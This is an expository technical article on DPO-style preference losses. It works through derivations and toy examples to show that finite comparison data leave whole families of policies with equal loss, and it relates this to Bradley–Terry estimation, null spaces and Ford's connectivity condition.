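# Why finite preference data do not determine a unique policy under DPO-style losses

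## Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes language models on human judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF fits a separate reward model to the judgments, then trains the language model by trial and error to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the judged pairs, without a reward model or trial and error. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the RLHF baseline at its best setting. Developers quickly adopted DPO or a variant for models including Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4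 340B (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

The DPO loss depends on the model only through the relative probabilities it assigns to the two responses in each pair. A language model can produce far more responses than any dataset compares, so very different models can fit the same data equally well, including models that almost never produce any of the responses in it. The full derivation below shows the cancellation that leads to this result.

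### Policies and the reference policy

A prompt x is the text a user gives the model, and a response y is a complete text the model returns. The policy π is the set of probabilities the model assigns to every possible response, which sum to one for each prompt. A language model builds a response from tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens, and their probabilities sum to at most one.

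In a toy example, the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the only possible responses are "Canberra", "Sydney", "I am not sure" and "Melbourne". A policy for this prompt gives each response a score and converts the four scores to probabilities with a softmax. Adding the same number to all four scores doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by the same factor.

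Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, normally a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. The reference stays fixed while π changes. Suppose that it gives the four responses probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The log-ratio

f(y) = log π(y) − log π_ref(y)

measures how far training has moved each response: zero means no change, and log 2 means that the probability has doubled. (The formulas leave out x, since everything here happens within one prompt.)

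### Preferences, rewards and the RLHF objective

To learn from comparisons one needs a model of how people make them. RLHF and DPO both normally use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each response a single number, its reward r(y), and sets the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ to

p(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

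The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If "Canberra" has reward 2 and "Sydney" has reward 0, the predicted chance that raters prefer "Canberra" is 88%. Rewards of 102 and 100 give the same prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) note in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the reward can be read as an Elo score, the rating used in chess.

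Giving each response a single reward restricts which preferences can be represented. For example, if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of rewards reproduces the cycle. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) traces this restriction to the goal of maximizing reward, which presupposes that all responses fall into one order. The argument below doesn't depend on whether human preferences have this form, because finite data fail to determine a unique policy even when they do.

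Given rewards, RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = (average of r(y) over responses y drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio under π, which is the sum of π(y)·f(y) over all responses. It is zero when π equals π_ref and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the strength of the pull towards the reference policy. This pull preserves some variety in the responses and keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate.

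In the toy case, let β = 2 and let the rewards be 2 for "Canberra", 0 for "Sydney", 1 for "I am not sure" and 0 for "Melbourne". The reference policy has J = 1.00. A policy that always answers "Canberra" gets the maximum reward of 2, but a penalty of 1.83 for its distance from the reference reduces its J to 0.17. The best policy lies between the two and has J = 1.19.

### Deriving the loss

That best policy has a closed form. For any reward function, the optimum of J is

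π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z, the normalizer or partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. The proof takes one line of algebra. Write r(y) as β·log exp(r(y)/β), collect the logarithms, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The term β·log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π_opt is the unique maximizer. In the toy case, Z is 1.82 and the values are as follows.

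| Response | π_ref | r | exp(r/β) | π_opt | log-ratio f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.4 | 2 | 2.72 | 0.598 | 0.40 |
| Sydney | 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.165 | −0.60 |
| I am not sure | 0.2 | 1 | 1.65 | 0.181 | −0.10 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.055 | −0.60 |

The closed form is of little direct use for a language model, because Z is a sum over all possible responses. What Rafailov and colleagues did was to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

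r(y) = β·f(y) + β·log Z,

with f the log-ratio of the optimal policy. A response's reward is thus β times its log-ratio, plus a constant that depends on the prompt and is the same for every response to it. For "Canberra" the sum is 2 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.60 = 2, as it should be.

Now substitute this into the Bradley–Terry model, which needs only the difference between two rewards. Both rewards contain the same β·log Z, and it cancels:

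r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β · [f(y_w) − f(y_l)].

Here y_w is the chosen ("winning") response and y_l the rejected ("losing") one. The bracket is the margin m, the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The probability that a rater prefers y_w is therefore σ(β·m), an expression that contains no reward model and no sum over responses. DPO replaces the unknown optimal policy in this expression with the policy in training and fits it to the data by maximum likelihood:

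L_DPO(π) = − (average over observed pairs of log σ(β·m)).

The margin m is easy to compute from four log-probabilities, two from the model in training and two from the reference. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) identifies the DPO loss as a case of ranking noise-contrastive estimation, which statisticians had already used to fit models with intractable normalizers. The technique compares candidates with one another, so the normalizer cancels.

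The quantity β·f(y) is called the implicit reward. It is the reward function for which the current policy would be optimal, up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an implicit reward can match any reward function up to such a constant. They also prove that two reward functions that differ by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal policy. The reparameterization therefore loses no generality, and the constant that Bradley–Terry comparisons leave undetermined does not change the optimal policy, provided that it is the same for every response to the prompt.

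*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also explains the margin as a change in relative odds. The reference policy gives "Canberra" odds of 4 to 3, or 1.33, against "Sydney", and π_opt gives odds of 3.62. The odds grow by a factor of 2.72, whose logarithm is the margin, 1. A policy identical to the reference has margin 0 on every pair, even those the reference orders correctly, so the loss measures improvement over the reference rather than correct ordering. The coefficient β converts margins into predicted preferences. A margin of 1 predicts an 88% preference when β is 2 and 73% when β is 1.

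Tang and colleagues show that a global minimizer of this loss is also the optimal RLHF policy for some reward function that minimizes the corresponding reward-learning loss. Azar and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for DPO that holds even when human preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model, as long as a minimizer exists. These results relate the minimizers of the two problems, but they identify a single policy only if the comparisons cover every response the reference policy can produce, which no language model dataset does.

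### One loss with three shapes

Several other methods train on pairs in the same way and differ from DPO only in how they penalize a given margin. The general form is

L(π) = average over observed pairs of g(β·m),

where g is a convex function that slopes downwards at zero, so that a model starting from the reference policy lowers its loss by raising the margins. Tang and colleagues arrive at this form by treating each pair as a classification problem, with the aim of putting the chosen response ahead. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use the same form to study three methods side by side.

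| Method | g(z), with z = β·m | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) | falls for ever, towards zero |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | lowest at z = 1, rises on both sides |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | falls to zero at z = 1, flat beyond |

Azar and colleagues designed IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) to keep the policy near the reference even when raters always agree. Their original loss pulls the margin itself towards 1/(2τ), where τ takes the place of β in the RLHF objective. Setting β = 2τ in the table's version gives the same target, and the two losses then differ only by a constant factor.

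The table's version of SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) departs further from the original. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), the version for human feedback, applies the hinge, a function that falls linearly and then stays flat, to raw log-probabilities, with no reference policy in the margin. It also adds a cross-entropy term that raises the probability of a target response and so keeps the model near its starting point. Later authors applied the hinge to log-ratios and dropped the cross-entropy term, and "SLiC" below means this later version. Dropping the term matters because it acts on the probability of a single response, while every loss in the table acts only on a comparison of two.

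### What cancels along with the normalizer

If we divide the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney" under the toy case's π_opt by ten, to 0.060 and 0.017, and give all the remaining probability, 0.92, to "Melbourne", the odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" do not change, so the margin is still 1. On a dataset that consists of the single pair "Canberra over Sydney", both policies have a DPO loss of 0.127. IPO and SLiC also give both policies the same loss, since g acts on the same margin. Under the RLHF objective, however, π_opt scores 1.19 and the altered policy −3.66, because the KL term covers all four responses and the ninefold rise for "Melbourne" makes that term large.

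A preference pair fixes the odds between its two responses but not their total probability, so different policies can have the same loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding the same constant to the rewards of only "Canberra" and "Sydney" therefore leaves the loss unchanged, but it changes the policy by moving probability between those two responses and the others. Adding a constant to the rewards of all four responses changes neither the loss nor the policy, because the normalizer cancels it.

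Fisch, Zayats and colleagues observe in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) that the DPO objective requires only that the preferred response be more likely relative to the other one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adds that the loss does not directly constrain where probability goes when it leaves the pair. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has three responses and trains on one comparison between A and B. The model can learn the preference correctly while A and B both lose probability to the unseen response C. The paper offers this as an explanation of why the probabilities of chosen responses often fall during DPO training. The example shows that the loss permits such a fall, but whether it happens in training also depends on the network and the optimizer.

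The reference policy does not supply the missing level either. It enters the loss for "Canberra over Sydney" only through the ratio of 0.4 to 0.3, and its probabilities for "I am not sure" and "Melbourne" are not used.

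## The set of policies with the same loss

The two policies that gave the same odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" also had the same loss. For any finite set of preference pairs, different policies can have the same loss, and we can count the independent ways to change a policy without changing its loss.

1. A DPO-style loss depends on the policy only through the margins of the observed pairs.
2. Each margin is the difference between the log-ratios of two responses to the same prompt, so adding one number to both log-ratios does not change it.
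3. The policy is unrestricted: it can give the possible responses any positive probabilities that sum to one.
4. The observed pairs do not connect all the possible responses to a prompt.

Every policy therefore belongs to an infinite family of policies with the same loss. If some response is unseen, meaning that it appears in no preference pair for the prompt, the family includes policies that give the seen responses an arbitrarily small total probability.

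Premises 1 and 2 only restate the form of the loss. Premise 4 depends on how many of the possible responses appear in the data. In *C2-DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) trained models on a version of the UltraFeedback dataset with one pair of responses per prompt, which leaves almost every possible response unseen. Premise 3 is an idealization because it describes a lookup table with a separate entry for each response, whereas a neural network computes all the probabilities from the same parameters. Shared parameters affect which of the equal-loss policies training reaches, and may prevent it from reaching others, but a policy's loss does not depend on how its probabilities are computed.

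### Preference pairs as vectors

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, to which the reference policy gives probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Four raters compare A with B, and three prefer A. Nobody compares C or D with anything.

In their 2024 paper on overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues write each labeled pair as a query vector q, with +1 at the chosen response, −1 at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. If f is the list of the four log-ratios, the margin is the dot product of q and f. For a rater who chose A over B, q is (1, −1, 0, 0) and the margin is f(A) − f(B). Stacking the query vectors gives a matrix Q with one row per label and one column per possible response.

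| Label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A over B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A over B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B over A | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The product Qf lists all the margins, so the loss is

L = average over rows i of g(β · (Qf)_i).

With DPO's choice of g this is a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. Each possible response is a feature and its log-ratio is the weight to estimate. The regression thus has one unknown weight for every text the model could produce, and only as many observations as there are labels. (With several prompts, Q has a column for every combination of prompt and response. No pair crosses from one prompt to another, so one can treat each prompt separately.)

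The null space of Q is the set of vectors u for which Qu = 0. If u belongs to it, then

Q(f + u) = Qf + Qu = Qf.

Every margin stays the same, so the loss does too, for any function g. In the example, Qu is zero exactly when u(A) = u(B). The entries for C and D can take any values, because their columns contain only zeros. Reversing a label multiplies its row by −1, and collecting the same label again repeats a row. Neither changes the solutions of Qu = 0, so the null space depends on which responses raters compared, not on which they preferred.

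### One free constant per component

The comparison graph determines the null space for any dataset. Each possible response to the prompt is a point in this graph, and a line joins two points if some rater compared them. The equation Qu = 0 requires u to have the same value at both ends of every line, so u must be constant across each component, a group of responses that comparisons link directly or through others. Conversely, any vector that is constant on each component solves the equation, so the null space has one free constant per component. An unseen response has no lines, so it is a component by itself and has its own constant.

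The requirement that probabilities sum to one removes one degree of freedom from these constants. Adding u to the log-ratios gives the values π_ref(y)·exp(f(y) + u(y)), which generally do not sum to one. Subtracting the logarithm of their sum from every log-ratio is the only overall shift that makes them sum to one. For a prompt whose responses form c components, one can therefore choose c − 1 numbers independently without changing the loss.

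The same result is easier to picture in terms of probabilities. Adding a constant to the log-ratios of a component multiplies all its probabilities by the same factor, so the odds inside the component stay as they were and only its total changes. Starting from any policy π, one gets every other policy with the same margins by choosing positive totals P₁, …, P_c that sum to one and setting

π'(y) = P_k · π(y) / (total of π over component k), for each y in component k.

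The pairs do not affect how the policy divides its probability among the components. For the four responses, different sets of comparisons give the following counts.

| Pairs that raters compared | Components | Free dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| none | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} | 3 |
| A–B | {A, B}, {C}, {D} | 2 |
| A–B, C–D | {A, B}, {C, D} | 1 |
| A–B, B–C, A–C | {A, B, C}, {D} | 1 |
| A–B, B–C, C–D | {A, B, C, D} | 0 |

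If a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and the data compare only A with B and C with D, every response appears in the data but the policy still has one free dimension, because no label determines how to divide probability between the two pairs. If the data instead compare A with B, B with C, and A with C, the last comparison adds no constraint, since its margin is the sum of the other two. The margins determine the policy only if the comparisons connect all four responses.

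For a prompt with N possible responses, the policy has N − 1 free dimensions before any data, and each new comparison removes at most one. The UltraFeedback version has one pair per prompt, which leaves N − 2. The original dataset has four responses per prompt, which form six pairs, but using all six would remove only three dimensions. The free dimensions add up across prompts, and a prompt without any pair keeps all N − 1.

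Rafailov and colleagues reason that there are far more combinations of prompt and response than labels, so Q probably has a non-trivial null space (one that contains more than the zero vector) and many policies share the minimum. Their conclusion is right, but a non-trivial null space is not enough to establish it. The null space is non-trivial for every dataset, even one that compares every response with every other, because it always contains the vector of ones. That vector corresponds to adding a constant to every log-ratio, which never gives a second valid policy. Several policies share the minimum when there is a second component, and having far fewer labels than responses guarantees one, because joining N responses takes at least N − 1 comparisons.

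### The minimizers for one compared pair

Let β = 1 in the four-response example, and write m for the margin of A over B. The DPO loss per label is

−(3/4)·log σ(m) − (1/4)·log σ(−m).

The loss is lowest when the predicted preference matches the observed share, σ(m) = 3/4, which gives m = log 3, or about 1.10. The reference policy makes A twice as likely as B, and a margin of log 3 triples those odds, so every minimizer has π(A) = 6π(B). C and D can have any probabilities, as long as all four sum to one.

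| π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | π(D) | Odds of A against B | DPO loss per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 7 | 0.565 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 6 | 0.562 |
| 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.745 | 0.248 | 6 | 0.562 |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 6 | 0.562 |

The first row is the reference policy and the last three rows are minimizers. Moving from the third row (0.6, 0.1) to the fourth (0.006, 0.001) subtracts log 100 from the log-ratios of A and B and adds about 1.20 to those of C and D. The third-row policy gives one of the compared answers 70% of the time, and the fourth-row policy does so 0.7% of the time. The loss is also lower for the fourth row than for the second, which gives A and B a total probability of 0.8 but has odds slightly above the ones that minimize the loss.

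The minimizers differ in their implicit rewards (β times the log-ratios). In the third row, the implicit reward of C is 0.69 below that of A, so under the Bradley–Terry model about a third of raters would prefer C to A. In the fourth row, it is 5.11 above that of A, so 99.4% would prefer C. Nobody compared C with A, so both predictions are consistent with the labels.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the DPO loss as a measure of how well a policy predicts preferences. The policies in the last three rows of the table are equally good by that measure. The paper therefore cautions that accurate preference prediction does not show that the generated responses have improved.

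Asadi and colleagues draw the set of solutions for one pair. One axis is the probability of the chosen response and the other is the probability of the rejected response, and the policies that are possible fill the triangle where the two sum to at most one. The optimal policies lie on a straight line through this triangle. For labels that favor y_w with probability 1 − ε, the line is

π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) = ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β) · π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l).

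Setting ε = 1/4 and β = 1 again gives π(A) = 6π(B). In the drawing, this equation is a line that starts near the corner where both probabilities are almost zero and ends at (6/7, 1/7), where C and D have zero probability. The line has one dimension because one equation constrains two unknown probabilities. The set of policies in the example has two dimensions, because the drawing leaves out how the remaining probability is divided between C and D. For a real prompt, almost all the free dimensions come from dividing the remaining probability among other responses in this way.

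### How the pull towards the reference policy disappears

Since the DPO loss comes from the RLHF objective, it may seem that the KL penalty in that objective should still have some effect. Asadi and colleagues show that the same loss also follows from a weaker objective, which applies the penalty only to the responses in the dataset:

(average of r(y) over responses y drawn from π) − β · (sum of π(y)·f(y) over compared responses y).

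At the optimum of this objective, r(y) equals β·f(y) plus a constant for every compared response y that the policy can produce. The constant differs from the one in the original derivation, but it cancels in the same way and leaves the same DPO loss. The objective does not penalize probability on unseen responses, so any probability not assigned to the compared responses goes to the unseen response with the highest reward.

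In the example with four responses, the two objectives have very different optima. Suppose the true rewards are log 3 for A, C and D and 0 for B. The ordinary RLHF objective with β = 1 then has its optimum at (0.462, 0.077, 0.346, 0.115). The weaker objective gives A and B only 0.147 and 0.025, and lets C and D share the remaining 0.828 in any proportion. All these policies have odds of 6 for A against B, so they all minimize the DPO loss on the four labels.

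In this example the weaker objective reduces A to 0.4/e, about 37% of its reference probability. Asadi and colleagues prove that a compared response's probability falls by at least this proportion if its reward is no higher than the best reward among unseen responses, which they expect is usually true. They suggest that this explains why both probabilities in a pair tend to fall during DPO training. This explanation is weak on its own, because the optimum of the full RLHF objective minimizes the DPO loss equally well.

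A decomposition of the loss shows more precisely where the restraint goes missing. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the problem likelihood underdetermination, and they split the DPO loss into two parts. For a single pair in which a share p of raters prefer A, with z = β·m, the loss per label is

−(p − 1/2)·z + KL(fair coin ‖ coin with heads probability σ(z)) + log 2.

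The first part decreases as the margin moves towards the majority's choice. The KL part is zero when z = 0 and positive otherwise, so it pulls the margin back towards the reference policy's margin. In the example, the terms are −0.275, 0.144 and 0.693, and they add up to 0.562.

Guo and colleagues then consider a KL part that covers every pair of responses, labeled or not. This version penalizes a change in the odds between any two responses, so it is zero only when the policy equals the reference. Ordinary DPO computes the KL part from the labeled pairs alone, so it depends only on the odds within those pairs, and the ambiguity returns. In the comparison graph, the full version has a line between every two responses, while ordinary DPO has only the lines in the dataset. The part of the loss that depends on the labels cannot remove the ambiguity, because it raises the log-probability of A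 and lowers that of B with equal weight, so a shift common to both cancels.

Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not always narrow the set of policies with the same loss. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives an example with three responses, of which the reference policy produces only the first two. The first is better than the second, and both are far better than the third. Raters compare responses drawn from the reference policy, and the example assumes unlimited comparisons, so there is no sampling error. A policy that ranks the first two correctly but gives most of its probability to the third can still satisfy the DPO objective. The KL penalty in RLHF would be infinite for such a policy, because it gives probability to a response that the reference policy never produces. For language models the example is a limiting case, because a softmax never assigns a probability of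 exactly zero. The third response represents responses so improbable under the reference policy that no realistic sample contains them.

### When minimizers must share their margins

Any policy with the same margins as a minimizer is also a minimizer. Under DPO and IPO, all minimizers also have the same margins, provided that some policy with finite log-ratios attains the minimum. This is because g is strictly convex for both losses, meaning that the line segment between any two points on its graph lies above the graph except at its endpoints.

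Suppose two policies both reach the minimum but give some observed pair different margins. If we average their log-ratios response by response, each new margin is the average of the two original margins. Because the loss is strictly convex in the margins, its value at these new margins would be below the minimum, which is impossible. The two policies must therefore have the same margin on every observed pair.

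The averaged log-ratios give probabilities that sum to less than one unless the two policies are identical. Adding a constant to all the log-ratios for a prompt restores the sum and changes no margin, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the requirement that probabilities sum to one as a convex constraint, but the set of log-probabilities whose exponentials sum to exactly one is not convex. The set whose exponentials sum to at most one is convex, and under DPO any member of it can be rescaled to sum to one without changing the loss.

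All attained minimizers of DPO or IPO thus form a single equal-loss family with exactly c − 1 dimensions per prompt. SLiC's hinge consists of two straight pieces, so averaging two policies need not lower the loss. This difference between SLiC and the other two losses appears in the four-response example when the raters split evenly.

| Loss (β = 1) | Best margin, 3 labels to 1 | Odds of A against B | Best margin, 2 labels to 2 | Odds of A against B |
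|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.10 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| IPO | 0.5 | 3.30 | 0 | 2 |
| SLiC | 1 | 5.44 | anything from −1 to 1 | 0.74 to 5.44 |

When two raters choose A and two choose B, the SLiC loss is 1 for every margin between −1 and 1, because raising the margin lowers the penalty on two labels by as much as it raises the penalty on the other two. The minimizers then have three free dimensions instead of two, and they include policies that make A more probable than B as well as policies that make B more probable than A. When all the raters choose A, every margin of 1 or more has a SLiC loss of zero. For SLiC, c − 1 is therefore only a lower bound on the number of free dimensions.

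For the same labels, the three losses also have different optimal odds. The optimum is 3.30 under IPO, which uses a squared penalty, and 6 under DPO. The choice of loss changes the odds the policy learns within the pair, but it doesn't further constrain the probabilities of C and D.

### The construction in the literature

Hejna and colleagues worked out the argument for robots. Their method, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), trains a policy on comparisons between two segments. A segment is a short sequence of states and actions, such as one attempt by a robot arm to open a drawer. The loss has the same form as DPO's, but it sums log-probabilities along each segment instead of using the log-ratio of a response. They show that DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both segments start in the same state.

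"Contrastive Preference Learning" proves that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited preferences, and its appendix shows why a finite number may not be enough. The example has one state and three actions, and raters compare only the first two, a₁ and a₂. If c₁ raters prefer a₁ and c₂ prefer a₂, the loss is lowest when α(log π(a₁) − log π(a₂)) = log(c₁/c₂), where π is the policy and α is CPL's temperature. With equal counts, the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both minimize the loss.

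The general construction starts from any minimizer. It first multiplies each action's probability by the matching entry of exp(u), where u is a vector in the null space that is nonzero for at least one action in the data. The loss stays the same, but the probabilities no longer sum to one. The construction then gives the missing probability to an action that appears nowhere in the data, which does not change the loss because no comparison involves that action.

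Applying the construction to the minimizer (0.6, 0.1, 0.225, 0.075), with u = −log 100 on A and B and the unseen response D absorbing the rest, gives (0.006, 0.001, 0.225, 0.768). As written, the construction does not work for every u. If u were +1 on A and B, their probabilities would become 1.63 and 0.27, and D would need a negative probability. Lowering the probabilities of the compared responses always works, because D can absorb what they lose. This is also the change that worries people who train models.

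Rafailov and colleagues carried the construction over to language models as a proposition about all losses of the form g(β·m). It has two conditions:

- the null space of Q contains a vector, other than zero, whose entries are zero at all unseen responses;
- for every prompt, at least one response is unseen.

When both conditions hold, the loss has infinitely many minima that put weight on unseen responses. The paper treats the unseen-response condition as trivial, since no dataset contains every possible response. It describes the null-space condition as harder to meet, but suggests that conflicting preferences can meet it, as when a prompt has three responses and two labels, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other y₂ to y₁.

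The null-space condition is no harder to satisfy than the other, because it holds for any dataset with at least one pair. The vector (1, 1, 0) has the same value at both responses in the pair, so it solves Qu = 0 whether the pair has one label, two agreeing labels or two conflicting ones. For a larger dataset, the vector with ones at every seen response and zeros elsewhere also solves Qu = 0, because each row of Q has its +1 and −1 at seen responses.

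Conflicting labels matter for a different step of the proof, its opening assumption that a minimizer exists. With a single label ranking y₁ above y₂, the DPO loss has no minimizer, because a larger margin always lowers it further. Fisch and colleagues prove that the optimal margins are infinite when the labels are one-sided in this way. IPO and SLiC reach their minimum at a finite margin even with one label, so for them the proposition holds without conflicting labels. The null-space argument applies to any policy, so equal-loss families exist under DPO even when the loss has no minimizer.

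The unseen-response condition ensures that some minimizers put weight on responses outside the data, as the proposition claims, but there can be many minimizers without it. With the pairs A–B and C–D, for example, every response appears in the data, but the loss still doesn't determine how probability is divided between the two pairs.

The three-response example of Rafailov and colleagues needs a small correction. They state that (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both minimize the DPO loss, as do infinitely many other policies that give y₁ and y₂ equal weight. Equal weight is right for CPL, where the loss as Hejna and colleagues write it contains no reference policy. In DPO, one label preferring each response gives a margin of zero, so the minimizers keep the reference policy's odds of y₁ against y₂. The two responses get equal weight only if the reference policy gave them equal weight. If it made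 y₁ twice as probable as y₂, the minimizers would keep that two-to-one ratio.

The policy (0, 0, 1) is a limit of minimizers but not a minimizer itself. With equal reference probabilities, the policies (t, t, 1 − 2t) all have a loss of log 2, however small t is. At t = 0 the margin contains log 0 − log 0, which is undefined. The loss cannot be extended to this point by continuity, because the policies (t, t², 1 − t − t²) also approach (0, 0, 1), but their odds of y₁ over y₂ grow without bound, and so does their loss on the label that prefers y₂. The loss is defined at (0.5, 0.5, 0) because y₃ does not appear in it. Asadi and colleagues mark the corner of their drawing that corresponds to (0, 0, 1) as a point that the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ approach from above.

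*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves the general rule that a minimizer must give positive probability to every response in the data that the reference policy can produce. The reference policy has a finite loss, so no policy with an infinite loss can be a minimizer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every response in the data has some chance of being preferred, so a policy that gives a response zero probability but its rival positive probability has an infinite loss. However, the rule sets no positive lower limit on the probability of a response. For example, (t, t, 1 − 2t) with t = 10⁻⁹ is a proper minimizer, and a model with this policy would produce y₁ or y₂ about twice in a billion attempts.

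## When every label points the same way

In the four-response example, three raters prefer A to B and one prefers B to A, and their disagreement gives the DPO loss a minimum at a margin of log 3. If the fourth rater also prefers A, the minimum disappears. With β = 1, the loss per label is then

−log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)),

which falls whenever the margin m grows.

| Margin of A over B | Odds of A against B | DPO loss per label |
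|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 297 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 44,053 | 0.000045 |

As the margin grows, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no policy with finite log-ratios minimizes it. Equal-loss families exist because raters left some responses uncompared, whereas this problem arises because raters compared A with B and all agreed. A pair with a single label is always unanimous, and Fisch and colleagues expect many practical datasets to have only one label per pair, or at most a few.

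### The condition for a finite estimate

Statisticians met this problem when they ranked competitors from game results. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a rating, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the set of ratings that makes the observed results most probable. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, uses the 2008 NFL regular season as an example in which this estimate does not exist. The Detroit Lions won no games that season, so lowering their rating always makes the results more probable, and no finite rating is best.

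In 1957 Lester Ford Jr. gave the exact condition for a unique and finite estimate. For every division of the competitors into two non-empty groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. This is easier to check on a win graph, which has an arrow from each competitor to every competitor it beat. The condition holds when the graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can follow the arrows from any competitor to any other.

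Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, point out that the condition can fail either because nobody compared a group with the rest or because the group never won against the rest. In both cases they suggest analyzing the groups separately. That works for a ranking, but a policy has to divide a total probability of 1 among all the groups.

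DPO fits the Bradley–Terry model with β·f(y) as the rating of response y, so Ford's condition applies. The DPO loss has exactly one minimizer if the win graph on all possible responses is strongly connected. The loss still attains its minimum, possibly at several policies, if each component of the comparison graph is strongly connected by itself. An unseen response meets this condition because it is a component with only one node.

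| Labels | Does some policy reach the minimum? | Free dimensions at a given loss-preserving set of margins |
|---|---|---|
| A over B three times, B over A once | yes | 2 |
| A over B four times | no | 2 |
| A over B, B over C, C over D | no | 0 |
| A over B, C over B, D over B | no | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over D, D over A | yes | 0 |

In the last row, the reference policy is the only minimizer because every response wins once and loses once. The two rows above it have connected comparison graphs, so the margins determine the policy, but no finite margins minimize the loss. With the chain from A to D, the loss approaches zero only as the probability of A approaches one. With the labels that all reject B, the loss approaches zero as B's probability becomes negligible relative to that of each of the other three responses, which can share the remaining probability in any proportion. One-sided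 labels can therefore leave the limiting policy undetermined even when the comparisons connect every response.

### Separation

The same condition has a counterpart in logistic regression, which is the form the DPO loss takes when we write the labels as a matrix Q. Moving the log-ratios from f to f + t·u adds t·Qu to the margins, so the loss doesn't change if u is in the null space of Q. If Qu has no negative entries and at least one positive entry, increasing t raises some margins and lowers none, so the loss keeps falling as t grows. Statisticians call data separated when such a direction exists.

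When four labels all choose A, one separating direction is (1, 0, 0, 0), which raises only A's log-ratio. Adding any null-space vector to it gives another separating direction. For example, adding −100 to the entries for both A and B gives (−99, −100, 0, 0). Moving in this direction lowers the log-ratios of both the chosen and the rejected response, but the loss still decreases towards zero.

Ford's condition, that the win graph is strongly connected, rules out separation. Each arrow in the graph corresponds to an entry of Qu, equal to u at the winner minus u at the loser. These differences sum to zero around any cycle, so if none is negative, all are zero. Every arrow in a strongly connected graph lies on a cycle, so if Qu has no negative entries, all its entries are zero and u is constant. If the graph is not strongly connected, some group never loses to the rest, and raising all the group's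 ratings by the same amount lowers no margin.

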